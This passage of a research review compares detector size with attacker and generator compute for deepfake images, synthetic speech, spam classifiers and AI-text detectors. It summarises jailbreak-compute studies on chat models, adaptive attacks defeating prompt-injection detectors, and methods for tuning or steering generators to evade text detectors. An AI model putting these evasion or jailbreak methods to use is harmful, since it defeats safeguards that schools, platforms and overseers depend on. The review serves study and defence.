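Tests of detectors built on DINOv2 and DINOv3 give some of the clearest evidence that larger detectors do better on unknown generators. Performance also depends heavily on how the model was trained, since the smallest DINOv3 model beat the largest DINOv2 model. Even the 7B DINOv3 model was uneven, with 96.0% accuracy on images from GPT-4o and 63.8% on those from Ideogram 2.

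Further tests suggest why DINOv3 transfers to new generators. Blanking out half the patches of an image lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points on average, but shuffling neighbouring patches lowered it by 5.6 points. The researchers conclude that it relies more on the overall structure of a scene, such as perspective and lighting, than on fine texture. Structural errors, such as shadows that fall in two directions, are common to many generators, whereas texture artefacts vary from one to the next. Fine-tuning the Large model on 720,000 real and fake images, with all the fakes from one generator, did not improve its accuracy, which stayed at about 75%.

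Larger detectors cost more to run. Yan (2026), in *LoRC*, compared three sizes of DINOv3 inside another detector:

| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy on circulating images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-L | 93.6% | 88.1% | 5.4 ms |
| DINOv3-H+ | 96.8% | 95.2% | 9.5 ms |
| DINOv3-7B | 97.4% | 96.4% | 85.4 ms |

Moving from the smallest model to the middle one halved the errors and less than doubled the running time. The largest model took nine times as long as the middle one and gained 0.6 points, and Yan chose the middle model as the default. Competitors who don't need to limit computation use larger models. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry from Ant International that combined two 7B models. The team had found that larger models and higher image resolution consistently improved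 detection. Its system handles about 2.2 images a second on one data-centre processor.

Comparisons across architectures can make size look more important than it is. *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Image Detection with Vision Transformers* (Srinanda, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on nearly 400,000 images of faces. Two detectors with 8 million and 26 million parameters had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.73, two with 85 million and 88 million had 0.93 and 0.94, and a combination of three models totaling 418 million had 0.97. But the two smallest were convolutional networks, an older design, and the rest were transformers with much broader pretraining. Effort, an existing detector with 210 million parameters, had an AUC of 0.90, lower than the detectors with 85 million and 88 million.

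Detector designs also differ in how much they benefit from varied training data. In *D^3*, Yang, Qian and colleagues found that detectors with similar accuracy after training on one generator performed differently when trained on several. Some did not learn the full range of artefacts, while others became more accurate on unseen generators but less accurate on those in the training set.

### Speech detectors

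Variety also mattered more than quantity in experiments on synthetic speech. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) trained detectors on fakes from up to 16 voice generators and, separately, on fakes based on up to eight collections of real speech, then tested them on ten other datasets. Training on 2,500 fakes from each of 16 generators worked better than training on the same total, 40,000, from one generator.

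Their measure of error again followed a power law in both the number of generators and the number of speech sources. Adding speech sources improved the detector's ranking of real and fake recordings, which lowered the EER, but sometimes reduced accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Adding generators mainly improved accuracy at that threshold. As with the Kazakh text detector, good ranking did not guarantee a usable threshold.

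The same researchers assembled 12,000 hours of training audio and sampled it so that no large dataset dominated. They compared their detectors with earlier ones from *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which had trained on 74,000 hours of speech, about 56,000 genuine and 18,000 altered or synthetic. All the detectors began as MMS or XLS-R models, which had learned from unlabelled speech in many languages. The error rates are averages over eight test sets from outside the training data.

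| Speech model | Parameters | Training audio | Average EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMS-300M | 317M | 74,000 hours | 6.61% |
| MMS-1B | 965M | 74,000 hours | 7.24% |
| XLS-R-1B | 965M | 74,000 hours | 4.47% |
| XLS-R-2B | 2.2B | 74,000 hours | 3.94% |
| XLS-R-300M | 317M | 12,000 hours, balanced | 2.14% |
| XLS-R-1B | 965M | 12,000 hours, balanced | 1.65% |

The 317M-parameter detector trained on balanced data made just over half as many errors as a detector with seven times as many parameters and six times as much training audio. Balancing the data may not fully explain the difference, because Huang, Mao and Qian had also added fakes from recent voice generators to fill gaps in the public datasets.

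Larger XLS-R models did better when the training data was held fixed. Tripling the parameters cut the equal error rate (EER) by 23% on the balanced data, and going from 965 million to 2.2 billion parameters cut it by 12% on the older data. The larger MMS model was worse on average than the smaller one. It made fewer errors on one set of celebrity recordings (1.8% against 2.9%) but many more on another test set (23.8% against 16.2%).

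The researchers also tested three of the detectors on speech from nine commercial services. The 2.2B detector caught 86.3% of it, the balanced 317M one 92.8% and the balanced 965M one 96.0%. For speech from the Qwen3 voice generator, the shares were 39.9%, 55.9% and 87.3%, a large gain from size between the two balanced detectors. On ElevenLabs voices, however, the 965M detector caught less than the 317M one, 86.3% compared with 92.1%. Every recording was synthetic, so the test did not measure false positives.

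*Scaling Laws in Model Fine-tuning for Audio DeepFake Detection*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, isolates size more carefully by comparing speech models that share an architecture and pretraining but differ in parameter count. Larger models needed fewer examples and generalised better overall. Their advantage was consistent on data like the training set, but substantially weaker on other languages and on voice generators they had not trained on. It also shrank when the audio was degraded, for example by noise, and a gap in error remained even at the largest size. Larger speech models therefore still help when audio differs from the training data, but by less than ordinary test scores suggest.

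More training audio does not close the gap either. In *Alethia* (2026), a general speech model with about a billion parameters did poorly on circulating deepfakes and on replayed and re-recorded fakes, even after fine-tuning on up to 12,000 hours of audio.

Pretraining explains much of the difference between speech detectors. Hurt, O'Donnell and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection*, kept three pretrained speech models fixed and trained the same small classifier on the output of each. All the training audio came from a single 2019 dataset. They measured these EERs:

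| Speech model | Parameters | ASVspoof 2021 deepfakes | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR-53 | 315M | 35.0% | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| WavLM Large | 316M | 9.7% | 31.8% | 32.1% |
| XEUS | 577M | 8.0% | 34.0% | 16.7% |

XLSR-53 and WavLM Large are the same size, yet their error rates on the 2021 deepfakes differ by 25 percentage points. XEUS, the largest, did best on two of these test sets and slightly worse than WavLM on In-the-Wild, a collection of recordings of celebrities and politicians. In three runs that differed only in their random starting point, the XLSR-53 detector had EERs of 10%, 14% and 41% on recordings from the dataset it had trained on. A researcher who trains each size only once could easily mistake this chance variation for an effect of size.

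Some small speech deepfake detectors match or outperform larger ones. *Do Compact SSL Backbones Matter for Audio Deepfake Detection?* (Kulkarni, Dowerah and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors built on 100M models with suitable multilingual pretraining performed comparably to larger and commercial systems. *Towards Explicit Acoustic Evidence Perception in Audio LLMs for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that a 7B audio language model consistently did worse than the 3B version when each received both the recording and its spectrogram. The paper suggests that the larger model relied more on accidental patterns in the raw audio, which would be the same shortcut learning that Pagnoni and colleagues found in text detectors.

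### The size of the generator

Deepfake studies measure the effects of detector scale far better than the effects of a detector's size relative to the generator's. None of these experiments trains small, medium and large versions of one image, video or voice generator and tests detectors against each, the way Zellers and colleagues did with Grover.

In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator of fixed size on each of 19 datasets and pitted it against detectors with about 40,000, 520,000 and 11 million parameters. Larger detectors did better, mostly on the most varied datasets, where the small ones missed subtle errors. On the simplest datasets, the generator copied the real images almost perfectly, and all the detectors performed poorly.

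Here a detector could succeed while being much smaller than the generator. A single standard layer in the narrowest part of this generator has about 147,000 weights, more than three times the total in the smallest detector. Yet every detector became highly accurate when the researchers raised the resolution of a set of medical scans from 32 to 128 pixels a side. Each detector had trained on output from the generator it was tested against, and larger images gave it more evidence, as longer samples do for text.

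Successive versions of commercial and open generators are a rough substitute for a controlled test. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares detectors on 33 generators at a fixed threshold. The table gives the accuracy of three of these detectors on two generator families. PatchCraft and B-Free were tested as their makers released them, while FOX was trained on the paper's own data.

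| Generator | PatchCraft | B-Free | FOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.2% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 85.4% | 98.9% | 87.2% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 87.9% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 38.5% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| Midjourney v5 | 70.6% | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 84.0% | 88.5% | 91.0% |
| Midjourney v7 | 85.8% | 77.0% | 79.2% |

The main network of Stable Diffusion XL has about three times as many parameters as that of version 2, but all three detectors did at least as well on XL. Accuracy fell on Stable Diffusion 3, which also has a different architecture. Midjourney does not publish the sizes of its models. B-Free and FOX did worse on its newer versions, while PatchCraft did better, so how hard a generator's images are to detect depends partly on the detector.

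The choice of generator affects how well detectors perform. In *REALIS* (2026), average AUC varied by about 0.31 between image generators, but by only 0.05 between categories of content. Those generators differ in architecture and training data as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

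## Experiments that give attackers and spam classifiers more compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured what happened as the attacker or the classifier got more compute. The attacker could revise an item after seeing how the classifier scored it, which happened in almost none of the experiments so far. The researchers fine-tuned language models as classifiers for six tasks, including telling spam from legitimate email, judging whether a film review is positive, and judging which of two words is longer. The classifiers came from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion).

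The attacker in these experiments is a search procedure. It takes a message that the classifier labels correctly, adds a short string of words or word fragments, and keeps revising the string until the label flips or the compute runs out. The attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled messages whose label flips. This counts both spam that gets through and legitimate mail that gets flagged, although a spammer gains only from the first. The strongest search also uses the classifier's weights, which a spammer would not normally have.

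### Size without training on attacks

Classifier size hardly affected accuracy on ordinary email. The smallest Pythia classifier labelled 98.0% of messages correctly and the largest 99.0%, while the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 classifiers both scored 99.5%.

Larger classifiers were not reliably safer once the attacker began searching. On spam, the attacker succeeded more often against a Pythia classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. But on film reviews, the success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% against the largest. On the word-length task, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on reviews but not on spam.

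Giving the attacker more compute had a much more regular effect. If ρ is the success rate and κ the attack compute, the results roughly followed

log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = *a* log κ + *b*,

so the odds of success grew as a power of compute. With *a* = 1, a value chosen for illustration, doubling the compute would raise a 2% success rate to 3.9%. For the strongest search on spam, *a* was generally smaller for larger Pythia models, which means that extra compute helped the attacker less.

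### Training on attacked examples

Howe and colleagues next trained the classifiers on attacked messages, a method called adversarial training. In each round, they ran the search against the current classifier on 200 messages and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 messages drawn from both the pool and ordinary mail. They also strengthened the search from round to round, because a fixed search soon stopped finding successful attacks.

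On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for classifiers of every size. Accuracy on ordinary items usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute in total because each round took more compute on a larger model. Canale (2026) estimated both effects in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, using the published spam data for eight Pythia sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters and a preregistered analysis plan. The training compute needed to reduce a fixed attack's success rate to 10% grew as *N*^0.60, where *N* is the number of parameters, while the number of examples needed fell as *N*^(−0.42). A classifier ten times larger would therefore need about 38% as many examples but four times as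 much compute.

### When both sides double their compute

Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own line. A slope of 1 would mean that if the defender doubles its compute, the attacker also needs twice as much to keep its success rate at 2%.

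On spam, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so at any one size the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. If the slope were 0.5, for example, and the defender doubled its training compute, the attacker would need only 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much compute to keep the same success rate. An attacker who also doubled would have about 1.41 times the compute needed. If the odds of success grow in proportion to compute, a 2% success rate would rise to about 2.8%.

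The researchers still think larger models could eventually favour defence. As models grow, the lines on the plot shift up and to the left, which means an attack takes more compute for a given amount of defence. If that continues, attacking a large enough classifier would take more compute than defending it.

Canale's estimate helps to explain the shift. The search runs the classifier at every step, so the same number of steps takes ten times as much compute against a classifier ten times larger, while the defender's training compute rises only about fourfold. Each tenfold increase in classifier size would then multiply the ratio of attack compute to training compute by about 2.5, in the defender's favor.

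### How far the trend can be extended

The evidence for the trend is reasonably good for the model sizes tested. Canale gives a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent on spam, and the estimates for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49. A fit that left out the largest model correctly predicted the compute required for that model.

Extending the trend to much larger models is riskier. The training procedure changed with size. The smallest classifiers trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the search they trained against strengthened at different speeds. Canale thinks this probably inflated the compute required for small models, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest models did share a procedure, but their exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. There was also weak evidence (*p* = 0.06) that the compute required rises more steeply at larger sizes.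 If the exponent reached 1, making the classifier bigger would no longer improve the ratio. The 2% success rate is hard to measure precisely because it is only about ten of the 500 test messages.

The attack axis also shows compute per message, while the defence axis shows one course of training that protects every message, so equal amounts on the two axes are not equivalent in practice. In one spam test, an attack using a millionth of the classifier's pretraining compute succeeded half the time. Adversarial training using 0.001% of pretraining compute cut the success rate to less than 10%. Ten such attacks would use as much compute as the training, which gives the defender an advantage over anyone who has to search separately for each of a million messages. An attacker who found one string that worked on many messages would avoid most of this computation. The defence axis also leaves out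 the compute needed to pretrain a larger classifier and run it on all incoming mail.

The upward shift depends on the attacker running the large classifier during the search, but some attacks need to run it much less. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the compute needed to make Qwen2.5 chat models answer harmful requests. These models are not detectors, but the experiment shows how the compute an attack needs changes with the size of the target. The table gives the average compute, in trillions of operations, at which each kind of attack first succeeded on half of the requests.

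| Target model | Search using the model's weights | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

Search used 20 times as much compute with the largest model as with the smallest. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so most of that increase came from running a bigger model. Templates used only 2.8 times as much compute, and their success rate within ten attempts fell only slightly, from 99% to 94%.

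An attacker can also search against a small model and use the result on a large one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with the 0.5B model and the newer Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests. Searching longer on the small model raised the success rate only a little, so this method saves compute but may not achieve a high success rate.

### Attacks that the training did not include

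Adversarial training protects best against attacks like those in the training set. Howe and colleagues had trained their classifiers on attacks that added a string to the end of a message. When they moved the string to a point 90% of the way through, the larger classifiers kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the start, classifiers of all sizes failed to resist the attack reliably, although this test needed more compute and they ran it only once per model.

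This result limits the extrapolation more than uncertainty about the exponent does. Larger classifiers generalised better to a small change in the attack, which is evidence that size helps, but an attacker can make a bigger change. The slopes on the plot of attack and defence compute were also worse for the defender when attacks were unlike those in training.

After training on a weaker attack, which adds random strings to messages, small classifiers became somewhat more robust to the strongest search, and large ones gained less. In Canale's analysis, no classifier trained this way reached the 10% target against that search on any of the four tasks. The search's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%.

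A model trained to resist one kind of attack can be more vulnerable to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training on attacks written in ordinary language. The extra training lowered the success rate of attacks rewritten by another model from 98% to 75%, but the success rate of attacks found by a search using the model's weights rose from 36% to 67%.

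Attacks designed for a particular defence often succeed more than standard tests suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) beat 12 published defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Four of the defences were separate detectors for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. Attackers who could see the detectors' scores succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% against the fourth.

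Three of those four detectors were classifiers built on BERT, and the attackers used a language model to suggest changes. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that adapting last helps, but weak evidence about how well a detector much larger than the attacker's model would perform.

### Earlier work on image classifiers

Researchers had already found that image classifiers become more robust only slowly as training compute increases. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The attacker could change every pixel, but only slightly. The best accuracy on attacked images grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much compute would raise accuracy from 60% to 61.4%.

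Other choices mattered more, such as adding a million synthetic training images, which gave a much better return. Model size also had a larger effect with these images. When the researchers tried to reproduce an earlier model that had scored 63.6%, the same training method gave them 59.9%. That unexplained gap is larger than the gain their law predicts from ten times as much compute.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) improved accuracy under attack for the same compute by choosing model size, data quantity and data quality together. They beat the previous record by one percentage point with a model a third of the size and the same training budget. With a larger budget, they reached 74% accuracy under attack, three points above the previous record.

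But their fitted law levels off at about 90%, and they estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre processors. People also scored only around 90%, because the attack had altered some images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Part of the ceiling therefore comes from scoring answers against the original labels. The spam experiments largely avoid this problem, since a few stray words at the end of a spam message do not stop it from being spam.

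*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a larger benefit from model size. Across many image models, each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. But the attacks in that average, such as random noise, overlaid shapes and image distortions, were not adapted to the classifier, so the result is better evidence about distribution shift than about an opponent who adapts.

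### More compute for each decision

A defender can also use extra compute when checking an item. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024 that reason before they answer. They let the models reason for longer but did not train them on the attacks.

The benefit of extra reasoning depended on how clear the rules were. On tasks with one unambiguous right answer, such as solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring a misleading message inserted into the prompt, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. On requests for harmful help, even people disagreed about which answers broke the rules, and attackers kept finding loopholes. Spam filtering probably includes both kinds of case. A message that steals passwords is clearly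 unwanted, but people disagree about which advertisements are spam.

Smaller open models can also benefit from longer reasoning. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, the share of inserted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. The prompt had told the model to ignore such instructions, and longer reasoning gave it more chance to apply that rule. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, as with OpenAI's models.

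The same study found that longer reasoning is riskier when attackers can read it. If each token has a small chance *p* of containing something harmful or secret, the chance that at least one of *L* tokens does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. With *p* at one in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In one test, the share of cases in which a 14B model's reasoning stayed free of the attacker's content fell from about 90% to below 20%. A spam filter can avoid this problem by returning only a label, but it would still have to generate up to 160 times as many reasoning tokens per message.

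Extra compute at inference also seems to work best alongside suitable training. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), an image-and-text model with only light adversarial training gained little from extra inference compute under a strong attack, but notably more when the attacker could make only smaller changes to the image. The paper's explanation is that extra compute helps when the attacked item still resembles something in the training data. If so, longer reasoning cannot reliably replace training on attacked examples.

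### A search procedure is not a small generator

None of these experiments directly tests whether a large detector catches the output of a smaller generator. In most of them, the attacker has a compute budget but no model to compare in size with the detector. Howe's attacker adds a few tokens to an existing message, whereas a language model that writes spam, or that researchers train to evade a detector, can change every sentence. Writing the whole message gives the model more ways to avoid detection, but it may also leave more evidence for the detector.

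One of the attacks used by Howe and colleagues comes closer to the case of a small generator facing a larger detector. A small language model proposes words, and the search keeps those that most mislead the classifier. For the Pythia classifiers, the proposing model was Pythia's 14-million-parameter version, and the largest classifier was about 800 times its size. On spam, extra attack compute helped the attacker more against larger classifiers than against smaller ones. The same was true in the Qwen2.5 family, where the proposing model had 0.5 billion parameters. On another task, judging which of two chatbot conversations was more harmless, larger classifiers did better in both families.

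Those classifiers had not been trained on attacks. After training on the strongest search, Pythia spam classifiers of every size also resisted this attack well, and larger ones gained no extra advantage when the attack changed. Here too, training on attacked examples protected classifiers more dependably than size did.

The researchers also checked whether perplexity would expose the added words. The attack raised average perplexity in nine of 21 items, and raised the highest perplexity of any ten-token stretch in only two. Perplexity varied so much between ordinary items that any threshold would either miss many attacks or flag many ordinary items.

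## Experiments in which generators are trained to avoid detection

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (2024) that training a language model to evade a detector takes little compute. They had Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, write pairs of texts. They then tuned the model to write more like the text in each pair that a detector scored as more human. A penalty kept the tuned model close to the original so that its writing would stay coherent.

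Less than a day of tuning the generator lowered the AUC of OpenAI's RoBERTa-large detector from 0.84 to 0.63. The generator's perplexity on human text, a rough check that it still worked, rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. With a weaker penalty, the AUC fell to 0.28 and perplexity rose to 11.7. GPT-4 judged the first tuned model's text more fluent than the original model's in 52% of comparisons, and the second's in 41%. In a separate test of a model tuned against the commercial detector Originality, 61% of human judgements favoured the original model's text.

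Detection fell more at the thresholds a school might use. The researchers tuned Zephyr, a 7B chat model, to write stories that evade the detector Originality. At a 1% false positive rate, Originality caught 89% of the stories before tuning, 32% after about two hours of tuning and 23% after a second round.

Llama-2-7B has about 20 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, so these results do not show a small generator evading a larger detector. The study's zero-shot detectors computed their scores with the original Llama-2-7B, so they were as large as the generator and used the probabilities of the model it was trained from. The AUC of the curvature test still fell from 0.81 to 0.47, and that of plain log-probability from 0.69 to 0.32.

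Tuning also removed most of the benefit of longer samples. Doubling the text length from about 120 tokens raised RoBERTa-large's AUC from 0.84 to 0.92 before tuning, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 afterward. Replacing the 7B generator with a 13B one made little difference to evasion (an AUC of 0.26 instead of 0.28), but GPT-4 preferred the larger model's text in 73% of comparisons.

### Paraphrasing with and without feedback

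Earlier attacks rewrote the generator's output without changing the generator. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) introduced DIPPER, an 11B model that rewrites whole paragraphs. They reported that its paraphrases easily evaded the detectors of the time and kept the original meaning.

In later studies, plain paraphrasing has been less effective at evading detection. In Nicks and colleagues' comparison, RoBERTa-large had an AUC of 0.95 on text rewritten by DIPPER, higher than on the original text. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) found that DIPPER raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUC from 0.71 to 0.81. A paraphraser is also a language model, so it leaves its own traces. Baidya and colleagues had a 1.5B model rewrite ChatGPT's answers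 twice to sound more human, without access to any detector. On one of their two datasets, no detector's AUC fell below 0.857, although fewer texts scored above the fixed threshold of 0.5.

Feedback from a detector makes paraphrasing far more effective at evading detection. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) paraphrased text with Llama-3-8B while a detector chose the most human-looking of up to 50 possible tokens at each step. Paraphrasing without feedback raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUC from 0.67 to 0.87, while paraphrasing with feedback from a different detector, RoBERTa-large, lowered it to 0.34. At a 1% false positive rate, the trained detector MAGE caught 77% of the text before paraphrasing, 62% after paraphrasing without feedback and 14% after paraphrasing with it. GPT-4o gave the guided paraphrases an average quality rating of 4.5 out of 5, compared with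 4.75 for the unguided ones.

*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trained a 4B paraphraser on scores from RoBERTa-large and Fast-DetectGPT. The average AUC of four detectors fell from 0.79 to 0.43, and at a 1% false positive rate they caught an average of 2.4% of the rewritten text. Once trained, the paraphraser needed only one attempt per text and no access to a detector. Here too the attacker had the size advantage, with more parameters than RoBERTa-large and the models behind the two zero-shot detectors.

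Some attacks change only how the generator picks its words. The method in *EASE* (2026) lowered the average AUC of five detectors on Qwen3-8B text from 0.952 to 0.879. The share of this text they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell more sharply, from 65.5% to 33.9%.

### A small model that steers a large one

Tuning a very large generator takes a lot of computation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing the Machine*, avoided most of it by tuning a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters to evade Fast-DetectGPT and using it to steer a larger one. At each step, they measured how tuning had changed the small model's probability for each token and applied the same change, at an adjustable strength, to the large model. If tuning had doubled the small model's probability for a word, steering at full strength would also double the large model's, before all the probabilities were rescaled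 to sum to 1.

Preparing the 8B model took about 14 hours, compared with 51 hours to tune Llama-3-70B directly. Steering increased the time to write a passage from 28 to 47 seconds. The table shows AUCs before and after steering, averaged over three datasets.

| Detector | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-70B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, scoring with the generator itself | 0.995 → 0.926 | 0.995 → 0.886 | 0.993 → 0.459 |
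| Fast-DetectGPT, scoring with outside 2.7B and 6B models | 0.996 → 0.739 | 0.989 → 0.772 | 0.876 → 0.259 |
| Binoculars, with two 7B models | 1.000 → 0.790 | 0.999 → 0.860 | 0.935 → 0.305 |

The paper's summary reports an average AUC drop of 70.4%. This is the relative fall for one detector on one generator, averaged over datasets, from 0.876 to 0.259 in the middle row. It was the largest such fall in the study, and detectors lost much less on Llama-3-70B. The researchers chose steering strengths that kept the loss of quality small. Two automatic measures of similarity to reference texts fell by at most 0.02 and 0.03.

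In the first row, the detector for Llama-3-70B used a 70B scoring model, far larger than the 8B model that did the steering, and did better than the version with small outside models. But the scoring model had also written the text, so the advantage may come from using the generator as the scorer rather than from size. The advantage was also not dependable, as the result for Mixtral shows.

### Larger and smaller detectors under the same attack

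Three of these studies attacked two sizes of the same detector, OpenAI's RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) and RoBERTa-large (356 million). The table gives AUCs before and after each attack. The first two attacks used feedback from the detector under attack, while the steering attacks used feedback from Fast-DetectGPT.

| Attack | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned 7B generator (Nicks and colleagues) | 0.78 → 0.53 | 0.84 → 0.63 |
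| Guided 8B paraphraser (Cheng and colleagues) | 0.75 → 0.11 | 0.79 → 0.15 |
| Steered Llama-2-13B (Wang and colleagues) | 0.90 → 0.79 | 0.89 → 0.79 |
| Steered Llama-3-70B (Wang and colleagues) | 0.82 → 0.56 | 0.81 → 0.56 |
| Steered Mixtral-8x7B (Wang and colleagues) | 0.70 → 0.55 | 0.70 → 0.62 |

Nearly tripling the detector's parameters helped a little in some cases and not at all in others. Against the guided paraphraser, neither detector caught any text at a 1% false positive rate. These results are weak evidence about much larger detectors, because the size difference is small and both detectors were trained on GPT-2's output. The spam experiments covered a far wider range of sizes, and size alone did not provide reliable protection there either.

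Attacks on the larger detector carried over better to the smaller one than the reverse. When RoBERTa-large guided the paraphraser, RoBERTa-base's AUC fell to 0.32. When RoBERTa-base was the guide, RoBERTa-large's AUC fell only to 0.56. Nicks and colleagues' results show the same pattern, with AUCs of 0.55 and 0.68 respectively. Even so, at a 1% false positive rate, RoBERTa-large caught only 0.6% of the text written to evade RoBERTa-base, down from 16% of the original text. An operator who published a small detector and kept a larger one private might therefore get little protection from the larger one.

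### Attacks on image detectors

Image detectors have a similar weakness. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector with an AUC of 0.97. Its AUC stayed above 0.94 when they compressed or blurred the images. Most of their attacks made small changes to the pixels of a finished fake, and one changed the generator's input instead. *Nearly Solved?* (2024) reports that attacks on such detectors cut their accuracy by about 70% to 99.9%, including attacks with direct access to the detector and attacks that could only query it. It also describes video attacks that survive compression, and later attacks that reduce the statistical differences between real and fake images, which helps them work against several detectors.

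These attacks optimise individual images, so they do not compare generator size with detector size. *Nearly Solved?* also notes that large detectors may be too slow to check images on phones and other weak devices, which is a reason to build smaller ones.

### Why moving last helps the generator

A fixed detector has to catch every version of a text that the generator might produce, because someone trying to evade it needs only one that passes. Its operator could catch more machine-written texts by lowering the threshold, but would also wrongly accuse more human writers.

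Suppose a detector catches 95% of a generator's drafts, and each draft passes or fails independently. A user who checks drafts until one passes will need 20 attempts on average. If a larger detector caught 99%, the user would need 100, but generating 100 drafts of a short text still costs very little. In practice, drafts on the same subject resemble one another, so some users would need more attempts. Training the generator to avoid detection makes most of these attempts unnecessary, because its first draft will often pass.

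Wang and colleagues proved a related result about tuning. If a fixed detector gives the generator's text a lower average "human" score than it gives real human text, some strength of tuning will raise the generator's average to the human one. The proof applies to detectors of any size, but it assumes that training finds the best possible solution. The resulting text may be poor, and even with the same average score, it can still differ from human text in ways that a new detector could use.

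Timing can also favour the detector. A student cannot revise an essay after handing it in, but the school can check it again a year later with a newer detector.

### Private detectors and limited queries

Keeping a detector private or limiting queries makes it harder to train against. Nicks and colleagues needed only about 10,000 queries for a useful attack, which cost less than $150 for the commercial detectors they studied. Ranganath and Ramesh's training needed roughly 240,000 scored paraphrases (eight for each of 10,000 texts, in each of three passes). A strict query limit would stop that on a commercial service, but they ran open detectors on their own computers, where no limit applies.

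A detector is also harder to train against if it returns only a label, "human" or "AI". Nicks and colleagues' method learns from pairs of texts with different scores, so it would have to discard every pair with matching labels. If the detector labels 90% of the generator's texts as AI, only 18% of random pairs are usable. At 99%, just under 2% are. The attacker therefore needs more texts when the detector is more accurate, and a larger detector would help to the extent that its size improved accuracy. But users would no longer see how confident the detector was, which matters when a school is deciding whether to accuse someone.

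An attacker can train against a public detector instead of the private one. Ranganath and Ramesh tested their paraphraser on two detectors it had not been trained against. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars caught 0.2% of its output and MAGE caught 8.9%. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes a 3B generator that the team tuned against a stand-in detector for a competition with hidden detectors.

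How well evasion transfers to another detector depends on how similar that detector is to the one used in training. When Nicks and colleagues tuned a generator against RoBERTa-large, Originality's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.69, probably because Originality uses a similar model. Winston's fell only from 0.53 to 0.46, and the AUCs of GPTZero and Sapling rose slightly. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise found that evasion transferred to other detectors but was strongest against the one used in training.

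### Retraining the detector

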